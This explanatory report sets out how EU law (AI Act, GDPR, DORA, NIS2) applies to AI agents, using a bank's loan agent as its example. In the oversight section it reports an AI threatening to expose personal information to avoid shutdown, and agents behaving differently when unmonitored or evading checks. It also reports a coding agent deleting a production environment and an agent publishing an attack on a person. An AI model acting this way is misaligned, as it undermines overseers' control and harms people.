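# How European rules on automated decisions, AI oversight and digital resilience apply to AI agents

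## What an AI agent is and which four laws apply to it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps toward a goal and carries them out through tools such as databases, email or payment systems, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, process invoices and write software. The European Union has no law specifically on agents, but four of its laws apply to them. The AI Act regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate lifts or medical devices. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose data an organisation handles. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology failures in the financial sector, and the NIS2 Directive covers cybersecurity in sectors that society depends on, such as energy and health care. Other EU laws can also apply, for instance when an agent publishes content on an online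 platform, but the debate over how much an agent may do on its own is mostly about these four.

### What separates an agent from a chatbot

A clerk at a bank that lends to consumers could paste a loan application into a language model, a program that answers text with more text, and get back a summary or even a recommendation. Nothing would happen to the applicant until the clerk acted on the answer. The bank could instead connect the model to its customer database, a credit reference agency and the system that sends out letters, and instruct it to handle applications from start to finish. The program would then read an application, query the databases, decide whether to lend and send the applicant the decision. That would make it an agent, and this loan agent will serve as the example from here on.

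*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes five traits of an agent, and the loan agent has all of them. It plans. Given only the goal of handling an application, it works out that it needs to check identity, income and existing debts, and in what order. It uses outside tools, which Nannini and colleagues regard as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. It carries out the intermediate steps without waiting for approval, though agents range from those that need a person's confirmation for every action to those that need none. It changes things outside itself, since the applicant receives a letter and the bank's books have a new entry. It also adjusts to results. If the credit agency returns no record, the agent might try another spelling of the name, ask the applicant for a payslip or pass the file to an employee.

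This combination makes agents legally awkward. If an agent early on mistakes another person's debts for those of an applicant with the same name, the error can lead to a rejection letter before any employee has seen the file. A clerk reading a chatbot's summary would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

European law also distinguishes an agent from the model inside it. The model is usually a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks. The agent is the whole system, including the model and the instructions, connections and permissions around it. When an agent runs on another company's model, the law therefore regulates the two separately, as Nannini and colleagues point out, and often two companies are responsible. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a short answer on its help site for the Act, makes the same distinction. It says an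 agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence their surroundings, and the loan agent fits that definition. However, the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

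### The AI Act: what is the system for?

The AI Act is product-safety law. Its stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and it pursues them mainly by regulating AI systems as they come onto the market and into use. The current wording, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), places most duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A provider or deployer outside the EU still falls under the Act if people use the system's output in the EU.

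The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears on a list in Annex III of the Act, or if it forms part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, where its failure could endanger people. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is on the list, so the loan agent is high-risk. An agent with the same architecture that matched supplier invoices against purchase orders would not be. Nannini and colleagues classify common business agents in this way and find that most share much the same technical design, but that the law treats them differently depending on the field they work in, the actions they take and the people whose rights those actions affect. Recruitment agents that rank candidates are high-risk,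 while customer-service agents that process refunds generally face only transparency duties, unless the company also uses them in credit or insurance decisions.

The duties for high-risk systems include human oversight. Providers must design these systems, and deployers must staff them, so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop them.

National market surveillance authorities, the same kind of body that takes unsafe toys off the shelves, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists financial institutions among the exceptions to this. The loan agent therefore stays under national supervision,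 which for a bank normally means its existing financial supervisor.

### The GDPR: whose data does it touch?

The GDPR is a rights law that protects individuals with regard to their personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It binds the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and processors, which are companies that handle it on a controller's behalf. Handling personal data is enough to bring a company under the law, which has no list of dangerous uses and no minimum company size. The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* calls the GDPR almost unavoidable for agents, since they process prompts, logs and system data even when their task has little to do with people. The GDPR clearly applies to the loan agent, which processes people's salaries and debts.

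The GDPR gives individuals the right to see their data, to have errors corrected and, under Article 22, not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Independent data protection authorities in each member state investigate possible violations and impose fines. Individuals can complain to one of these authorities or go to court for compensation.

A company that complies with the AI Act must still meet all of these requirements. The 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), restate that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two provisions. One of these allows the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias.

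### DORA and NIS2: who runs it?

Whether DORA applies depends on the type of organisation. It binds banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other regulated financial businesses, and aims to keep them working when their information and communication technology (ICT) fails or is attacked. ICT includes networks, software and bought-in services. DORA does not mention agents, but a bank must inventory, secure and test an agent as it would any other ICT, whether the agent decides on loans or tidies up server logs. If someone else supplies the agent, the bank also needs a suitable contract with them. Financial supervisors enforce DORA, including the European Central Bank for the largest banks in the euro area. Three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, also directly oversee the technology suppliers they have designated as critical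 to the sector.

NIS2 works in a similar way for a much wider part of the economy. It covers essential and important entities, which are organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and cloud services, usually with at least 50 staff or with both turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. It also covers some organisations, such as telecoms operators, regardless of size. The aim is to protect the networks and information systems these services run on. Each member state designates the authorities that supervise these entities.

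Banking is also on the NIS2 list, but for financial firms DORA's rules on ICT risk and incident reporting replace the corresponding NIS2 rules. The bank's loan agent therefore comes under DORA. NIS2 is more likely to affect the agent indirectly, through the cloud company whose servers it runs on.

Changing what the agent is used for, or who uses it, can change which duties apply. If the bank moves its agent from consumer loans to supplier invoices, the AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply, but DORA applies exactly as before and the GDPR still covers the names and contact details on the invoices. If a telecoms company uses the original agent to decide which customers may have a phone contract on credit, the AI Act and the GDPR apply much as they did to the bank, but NIS2 replaces DORA. The agent's autonomy is the same in both cases. Autonomy is part of the AI Act's definition of an AI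 system, but it does not trigger the main duties of any of the four laws. Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest, because it depends on whether a human took part in the decision.

### One company in several roles

The labels provider, deployer and controller describe what an organisation does with a particular system or set of data, so one organisation can have several of them at once. Suppose the bank's own engineers build the loan agent. The bank is then a provider under the AI Act, even though it never sells the agent, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. It is also the deployer, because its lending department uses the agent. Since the bank decides why and how to process applicants' data, it is the controller under the GDPR. It is also a financial entity under DORA.

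If the bank buys the agent, the software company that sells it is the provider. That company is typically also a processor under the GDPR if it runs the agent on the bank's instructions. The bank remains the deployer and controller. The developer of the underlying model, which may be an American firm, has its own duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

The division is not fixed. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes over the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A bank would take on these duties if it bought a general office assistant and used it to score loan applicants. Switching a general-purpose agent to another task often requires only new instructions and a database connection, so a company could become a provider without intending to make a product.

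### What applies in December 2026

Three of the four laws are regulations, which bind companies directly and in the same words in every member state, from the date each regulation sets. The fourth, NIS2, is a directive, so each member state has to pass a national law that achieves its aims, and companies then follow that law. The deadline for passing these national laws was 17 October 2024. Many governments missed it, some by more than a year, so a group with subsidiaries in several countries has to check the state of the law in each.

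| Law or part of a law | Position on 6 December 2026 | What this means for the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Applies since 25 May 2018 | Covers every application it handles |
| DORA | Applies since 17 January 2025 | Covers it as part of the bank's ICT |
| NIS2 | Applies through national laws, with different starting dates | Mostly indirect, through suppliers such as cloud companies |
| AI Act, prohibited practices | Apply since 2 February 2025; new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material since 2 December 2026 | It may not use harmful manipulation or exploit applicants' vulnerabilities |
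| AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Fall on the developer of the underlying model |
| AI Act, transparency | Applies since 2 August 2026; for the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, since 2 December 2026 | Relevant if it chats with applicants or generates content |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Main duties apply from 2 December 2027 | Not yet binding |
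| AI Act, high-risk systems in regulated products | Main duties apply from 2 August 2028 | Not relevant to a bank |

The two dates at the bottom of the table are recent. The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses for which they move to December 2027. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready on time. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Without such a standard, each provider has to work out for itself what the law requires, such as what counts as adequate human oversight of an agent.

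Postponement may also mean that some agents stay outside the high-risk rules after 2027. The 2026 regulation confirms a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the duties begin. If at least one unit of a given type and model was lawfully in use before the cut-off date, further units may follow without extra obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design brings in the full set of duties. This test is harder to apply to an agent than to a machine that leaves the factory finished, because the agent's owner may swap the underlying model or add a new tool several times a year. The recital explaining the grace period gives no example of a significant change, so a bank that launches its loan agent now might keep the exemption for years or lose it with the first big upgrade.

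### The two Digital Omnibus bills

The new dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of two bills that the Commission published on 19 November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. One of them amends the AI Act and is now law. Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems. It also softened a duty that already applied to every provider and deployer, who must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

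The other bill, on data, is still under negotiation. It would amend the GDPR, including its rule on automated decisions, and the rules on reporting cyber incidents. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' common position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow. They also prefer national entry points for incident reports to the single European one in the Commission's plan. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

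Talks between the institutions can begin only when Parliament has its own position. Rudl reported that this should come in February 2027, which now looks optimistic. The privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy alone in its *Ranking* of members of Parliament. In early December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that negotiations inside Parliament had paused because its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was divided. Even if the process goes smoothly, a bank planning its agent today has to work with the current GDPR.

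The loan agent is currently subject to a data protection law and a financial resilience law, which both apply in full, and to an AI law whose most relevant duties take effect in a year. Regulators, lawyers and researchers disagree about which law limits what an agent may do alone and whether that limit is in the right place. Their positions fall into five broad views.

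## The view that existing law already covers agents

On this view, Europe does not need a law on agents, because its general laws apply to agents as they do to other software. The law firm Steptoe writes that agents are "already subject to extensive regulation under EU law". Nannini and colleagues think the legislature left out any mention of agents from the AI Act on purpose. It defined AI systems by what they do, so that it would not have to amend the definition whenever engineers built them in a new way. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before companies were connecting language models to email and payment systems on any scale, and a definition tied to that year's technology would probably have missed today's agents.

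### The definition, element by element

The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) of the Act into seven elements. The bank's loan agent meets all of them.

An AI system must be machine-based, which any software is. It must also operate with some degree of autonomy, which excludes only systems that people control entirely by hand. A program that produces an output nobody has specified exactly is autonomous enough, so even a chatbot qualifies. The third element, adaptiveness, refers to a system that goes on learning while in use. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's memory and its adjustments to feedback as adaptiveness. That may be a little generous, but it doesn't affect whether an agent counts as an AI system, because the Act says only that a system "may" adapt.

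The system must also pursue explicit or implicit objectives. Handling applications from start to finish is an explicit objective, and tracking down a missing credit record, which nobody told the agent to do, is arguably an implicit one.

The fifth element, inference, is the main one that excludes ordinary software. A system must infer how to produce its outputs, using techniques such as machine learning. A script that rejected every applicant below a fixed income would not be an AI system, because people wrote all its rules. The loan agent relies on a language model trained on data, so it meets this requirement.

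The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the loan agent could produce all four. The Commission adds that a recommendation becomes a decision once a system applies it automatically. Finally, the outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Virtual environments include data flows and other software, so adding an entry to the bank's books is enough.

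The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. But it is hard to see how an agent built on a language model could fail the test for an AI system. Although Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) think the Act suits agents badly, they agree in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems.

### The Commission's answer on agents

The European Commission takes the same position. It says on its AI Act Service Desk that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", and that the rules for both therefore apply.

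Some of these rules are already in force, including the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The Commission highlights these bans and warns that developers may need to build safeguards into their agents to comply. The transparency rules also apply to agents that interact with people or generate content, so an applicant who chats with the loan agent should learn that it is a machine. The further requirements for high-risk agents start in December 2027 or later.

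Autonomy matters more for the model inside the agent. The Act has a separate class of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are so capable that their effects could spread widely through the EU's economy and society. A model can enter this class because it was trained with a very large amount of computing power or because the Commission designates it. According to the Service Desk, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive in a designation. A model trained with less computing power could therefore enter the class because it is good at running other software.

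The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, including those from its use in agents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, developers who follow the code test the model with tools attached and examine how it pursues a goal over many steps. They must always consider four risks, including loss of control over the model. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it. These requirements apply to the company that makes the model. They may make the bank's agent safer in general, but they don't determine whether the agent may turn down a particular applicant.

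### Working from the agent's actions to the law

Nannini and colleagues propose that a provider work out which laws apply by starting from what its agent does to the outside world. The provider lists every action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For each of the agent's tools, it then asks whether the tool processes personal data, connects to a product that generates data (such as a smart meter), publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. The loan agent's link to the credit reference agency processes personal data and operates in a regulated sector, so the GDPR applies and, because the user is a bank, so does DORA.

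The paper sorts business agents into nine categories. Recruitment agents and clinical agents that suggest diagnoses are high-risk under the AI Act. For agents in customer service, finance and IT operations, the classification depends on the task. An IT agent that restarts office servers is not high-risk, but one that helps to run critical infrastructure may be. Agents in the other four categories (coding, sales and marketing, research, and personal assistance) normally fall outside the high-risk rules, but other laws can still apply to them. For example, a personal assistant that reads its user's inbox is subject to both the GDPR and the EU's rules on the confidentiality of communications.

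The recruitment and coding agents make the clearest contrast, since a company could build both on the same model.

| | Recruitment agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Screens and ranks CVs, books interviews, drafts rejection emails | Writes and tests code, saves it to a repository, deploys it to a test server |
| Connected systems | Applicant database, calendar, email | Code repository, cloud servers, sources of software packages |
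| AI Act | High-risk, with the main duties from 2 December 2027 | Transparency duties only |
| GDPR | Applies to every CV, and Article 22 may apply to rejections | Applies where prompts, logs or test data contain personal data |
| Cyber Resilience Act | May not apply if customers use the agent only as a web service | Applies if the provider sells the agent as installable software with a network connection |

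The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, and its full requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The maker of a coding agent may have a legal duty today that the maker of a web-based recruitment agent does not. From December 2027, the recruitment agent will face much heavier requirements than the coding agent. Its provider cannot avoid them by calling it a scheduling assistant if it ranks candidates.

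Nannini and colleagues then arrange the provider's work in twelve steps, numbered 0 to 11, each depending on earlier ones. In step 0, the provider determines whether the product is an AI system and how many systems it contains. An agent that delegates to three specialist agents might count as one system or four, depending on whether the specialists are also on the market separately. The provider next works out who is responsible for the underlying model (step 1) and whether the system is high-risk (step 2).

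In steps 3 to 7, the provider builds a compliant system. It starts with quality management and then risk management, because it has to know the risks before it can decide how to govern data, where to require human confirmation and which permissions to withhold. Steps 8 and 9 cover the Cyber Resilience Act and the remaining laws. Step 10 is the AI Act's conformity assessment, which most providers of Annex III systems can carry out themselves. In step 11, the provider monitors the agent in use and returns to risk management if the agent's behaviour changes.

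The paper by Nannini and colleagues treats the inventory as the foundation of everything else but leaves it until step 9. Adam Leon Smith, who wrote a short summary of the paper, advises "Inventory first, classify second". This order seems better because a provider can hardly tell whether an agent is high-risk before listing what it does.

### Agents that can do almost anything

The method works well for an agent with one job but is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, whose provider may not know whether customers will use it to plan holidays or rank job applicants. Because high-risk status depends on the intended purpose, a provider might try to avoid the rules by describing that purpose vaguely.

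The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This considerably strengthens the view that existing law already covers agents, since it would bring many general-purpose agents under the strictest rules by default. However, the guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding.

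*Mind The Gap* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that a law built on a fixed intended purpose is flawed, because an agent finds its own route to a goal and its developer cannot foresee the individual steps. This seems only partly right. The loan agent's purpose is to assess applicants, and it remains high-risk whether it checks income or debts first. The objection is stronger when applied to risk assessment. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with *k* tools, working through *n* steps, can take up to *kⁿ* paths. With ten tools and six steps, that is a million. Listing ten tools in the inventory is manageable, but nobody can test a million paths one by one. If the agent can also find and connect to new tools by itself, the inventory soon goes out of date.

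### Agents as tools under the GDPR

Existing law can only work if someone is answerable for what an agent does on its own. The University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* describes a 2026 study by Professor Ana Beduschi, who argues that the GDPR already provides for this. Agents "remain tools, albeit sophisticated ones", and the people or companies that deploy them are responsible. An agent cannot be a controller. If the loan agent decided to consult a second credit agency, the bank would be responsible for that decision. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that Spain's data protection authority takes the same position.

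Beduschi's support for the view has limits. Beduschi considers the GDPR an appropriate baseline but argues that agents strain it because they influence how data is processed, for instance by choosing methods and the order of tasks. This can make individual rights harder to exercise. If a rejected applicant asks the bank to erase their data, the bank can delete the file, but the data may already have influenced how the agent makes later decisions. Beduschi therefore wants impact assessments, audits and continuous monitoring alongside data protection, and argues that as agents become more autonomous, safeguards should shift from involving a person in each decision to supervising the whole system, with the power to stop it.

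### Coverage without a limit

A law can cover agents without limiting what they do. The European Commission interprets the definition of an AI system broadly in its guidelines, but acknowledges in the same document that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act.

Gardhouse and colleagues recount a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine business in its office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. In a Brussels office, the agent would have met all seven elements of the AI Act's definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), and its customers would have had a right to know they were dealing with AI. But the Act would not have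 capped its discounts or required a person to approve the gift.

That may be sensible when only the company running the agent stands to lose. It is harder to defend when an agent outside the high-risk categories can injure other people, and here Nannini and colleagues find a gap in the law. The EU's general product safety rules probably do not cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does, but it deals with security, not with harm that an agent causes in normal operation. They conclude that no EU law requires these agents to be safe in normal operation before they go on sale. Victims may be able to claim compensation afterwards under the revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software.

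Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the AI Act if its behaviour drifts over time in ways its provider cannot trace, because the provider cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed. They describe the law as "operating as designed" and do not regard this as a failure, though it seems at first to contradict the view that existing law already covers agents.

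The view is right that existing law covers agents, and the finding supports this, because a law that keeps a product off the market applies to that product. But the finding undermines the more optimistic version of the view, in which a provider identifies its duties, works through the twelve steps and ends up with a lawful product. Some agents may not have a lawful version yet. The paper concedes that no one has published the methods a provider would need to prove compliance, at least where several agents work together.

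The postponement of the high-risk duties weakens the point further. Nannini and colleagues described their conclusion as the current legal position in April 2026, when the duties were still due to start that August. Their conclusion will now have no practical effect on recruitment or credit agents until December 2027. Until then, the high-risk rules do not prevent a company from selling a recruitment agent that drifts, and the grace period may exempt some of these agents for longer.

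## The view that the AI Act's oversight duties do not fit agents

Some critics accept that the AI Act covers agents but doubt that its main safeguard, human oversight, can work on them. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can follow what they do and step in, but companies buy agents largely to avoid the need for such supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues make the fullest version of this argument, finding the oversight rules poorly suited to systems meant to run mostly without people. The rules apply only to high-risk systems, so part of the dispute is about which agents count as high-risk.

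### Which agents need an overseer

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It lists particular uses within each area, and an agent that does something else there is not covered. Credit assessment is listed only where the borrower is a natural person, so the high-risk duties would not apply if the bank used its loan agent for limited companies instead. The European Commission thinks this is true even where the agent looks into the finances of an owner who backs the company's loan.

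In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of high-risk status, so adding a person to the process does not change the classification. The bank's agent would still be high-risk even if a clerk signed every decision.

### The exemption, and why profiling defeats it

Article 6(3) lets a provider judge for itself whether a listed system is exempt because it has little influence on the decision. To qualify, the system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

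The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" cannot, because the label is already a judgement. A tool that shows an official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory unless it also recommends an outcome in the case.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Judging whether someone will repay a loan is profiling, but grouping people by age is not necessarily. If the bank limited its agent to analysing an applicant's spending habits and passing the result to an officer, the agent would still be profiling the applicant and would remain high-risk, even if that work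 counted as preparation.

Under the Commission's draft, a provider could not get round this by splitting the loan agent into four smaller agents, which read documents, query databases, score applicants and write letters, and claiming the exemption for all but the one that scores applicants. The draft treats linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it explicitly mentions agentic systems. Only a function that is truly separable and does not feed into the decision can keep the exemption. Few agents that handle a listed task from start to finish could therefore qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3).

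### Agents sold for general use

Under the draft, general-purpose agents are high-risk by default unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion of the scope" of the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the default because lawyers had not settled whether an authority could look past the purpose a provider had written down. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

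Ruling out high-risk uses can leave customers without the provider's help if they adapt the system for such a use. If a bank turns an office assistant into a loan agent, the bank becomes the agent's provider, and the 2026 amendments require the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty disappears if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A cautious provider will specify this, and the bank could then be responsible for designing the oversight of an agent that it has no right to examine.

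Classification can be difficult even for narrower systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 AI uses. The Commission's examples may have since reduced that figure, but some agents are still hard to place. For example, an agent that trains employees on the job is high-risk if the employer counts as a vocational training institution, but it is unclear whether the employer does.

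### What the provider and the deployer must do

Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, who can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In each case, the people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The lending officer knows that the agent sometimes confuses people with the same name, and can see which records it used |
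| Stay aware of automation bias | The officer does not approve a rejection just because the last fifty were right |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer can tell whether a low score reflects heavy debts or missing data |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can grant a loan that the agent refused |
| Intervene or stop the system in a safe state | The officer can halt the agent without leaving applications half processed |

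Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. The Act turns this psychological concept into a legal one, but it only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency. An officer who agrees with the agent 99 times out of 100 breaks no rule by doing so, and the Act sets no minimum for how many of the agent's mistakes an overseer should catch.

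Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the agent according to those instructions, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. A bank that builds its own agent also has the provider's duties.

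Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles. The provider must tell the deployer which oversight measures to take, but they find nothing that clearly obliges the deployer to take them. They doubt that the general duty to follow instructions covers complex oversight arrangements, and they regard the monitoring duty as passive observation. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), by engineers at the German association VDE, however, describes Article 14 as imposing operational duties on deployers too.

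VDE's reading seems closer to how a court would see it. If the instructions tell the bank to have an officer confirm every rejection, and the bank sends the rejection letters out unread, the bank would find it hard to argue that it followed them. Vague instructions are a bigger problem, because the bank's duty to monitor depends on what they contain.

### The critics' case

The critics' more basic objection is that lawmakers designed the Act for a different kind of system. A conventional credit-scoring program produces a number, and an officer can review it and the data behind it before acting. The loan agent might take thirty steps before it produces a letter. The officer who reads the letter may not know that at step four the agent tried another spelling of the applicant's name and found someone else's debts. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes that a person can understand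 a system's behaviour in real time, which is difficult when an agent works faster than people can read or passes tasks to other agents.

They have similar doubts about the stop button. An automatic kill-switch works only if its designers have foreseen what should trigger it, and nobody can undo an agent's actions without an earlier state to return to. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point to irreversible orders and financial transactions. They also describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. A stop button would have been of little use after the deletion.

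The Kiro case is weaker evidence against Article 14 than it first appears. Coding agents normally fall outside the high-risk list, so the oversight duties probably would not have applied to Kiro even if they had been in force. The same is true of the other example, an agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its software contribution. These incidents are better evidence that the high-risk category is too narrow.

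Agents may also behave in ways that make oversight less reliable. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude access to a fictional company's emails and a broad goal to pursue. When Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information about someone unless they relented. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research suggesting that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they do not. An overseer who samples an agent's work under test conditions could therefore judge it too favourably. Bristows adds that a developer who rewards an agent for reaching its goal may accidentally reward it for evading a check.

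The supply chain also makes oversight difficult. The agent's provider must help overseers interpret outputs and spot failures, which requires detailed knowledge of the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough for this. The code of practice for the most capable models does not fill the gap, since it contains no specific measures against loss of control, such as emergency stops for agents. The provider sits between the model developer and the bank, so it has to design oversight with only partial knowledge of the model and of the bank's applicants.

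Gardhouse and Oueslati go too far when they write that Article 14 frames oversight mainly as human attention, and that real control of an agent depends instead on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging. Article 12 already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 14 also lets providers build in alarms, and a provider of a fast agent could hardly make oversight effective without them.

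### Approving, watching or reviewing

The bank could have an officer approve each of the agent's actions, let the agent work while someone watches and can intervene, or check its decisions afterwards. Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not specify which of these methods to use.

In theory, having a person approve every action gives the most control. The Act comes close to requiring this in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a station's cameras against a watch list. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers would have had little need for this rule if Article 14 already required prior approval everywhere. Approval can also be poor oversight. Bristows warns that approving every step creates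 a bottleneck "that, in practice, busy teams wave through". An officer who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day is likely to fall into automation bias.

Watching with the power to intervene best fits the wording of Article 14, which refers to monitoring, intervening and stopping. It suits an agent that works at human speed on a few cases. Nobody can follow several hundred loan applications at once, so at that scale the software has to alert the officer when something looks odd, and the quality of the oversight depends on how good those alerts are.

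Review afterwards is the hardest form of oversight to reconcile with Article 14, because the reviewer cannot stop an action that has already happened. But the Act requires overseers to have the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". If a loan officer checks the day's rejections every evening and can reverse them before the letters go out, the applicants lose very little. Checking a week later, when some applicants have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, would be much harder to defend.

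The draft European standard on human oversight seems to allow this flexibility. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, has separate clauses on retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters have at least considered the critics' central problem. Other clauses cover how quickly an overseer must react, overload, and testing for automation bias. One way to test for that bias would be to put some wrong recommendations in the officer's queue and count how many the officer catches.

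A regulator would learn more from a test of that kind than from paperwork. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that checklists based on Article 14 are simple to use but may be inadequate for the Act's purpose of reducing risk. A provider can tick the box for a stop button even if no one would press it in time. The list of possible requirements is also open-ended, ranging from the overseer's skills to the maximum length of a shift.

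### When a drifting agent becomes a different product

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment if the system later undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Even a large change is therefore not a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the first assessment.

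Bristows takes three kinds of change from the work of Nannini and colleagues, and the loan agent could undergo all of them:

- It might choose between two credit agencies on a documented list, depending on which one has better records. If the provider foresaw and tested this, it is unlikely to be a substantial modification.
- It might go on learning from officers' corrections, so that the model itself changes. This may be a substantial modification, though the changes usually stay within limits that the provider designed.
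- It might drift. Over several months it could store notes on earlier applicants and start skipping the income check for people with certain employers, or find that files marked "urgent" never reach the officer's queue. Nobody designed or expected this.

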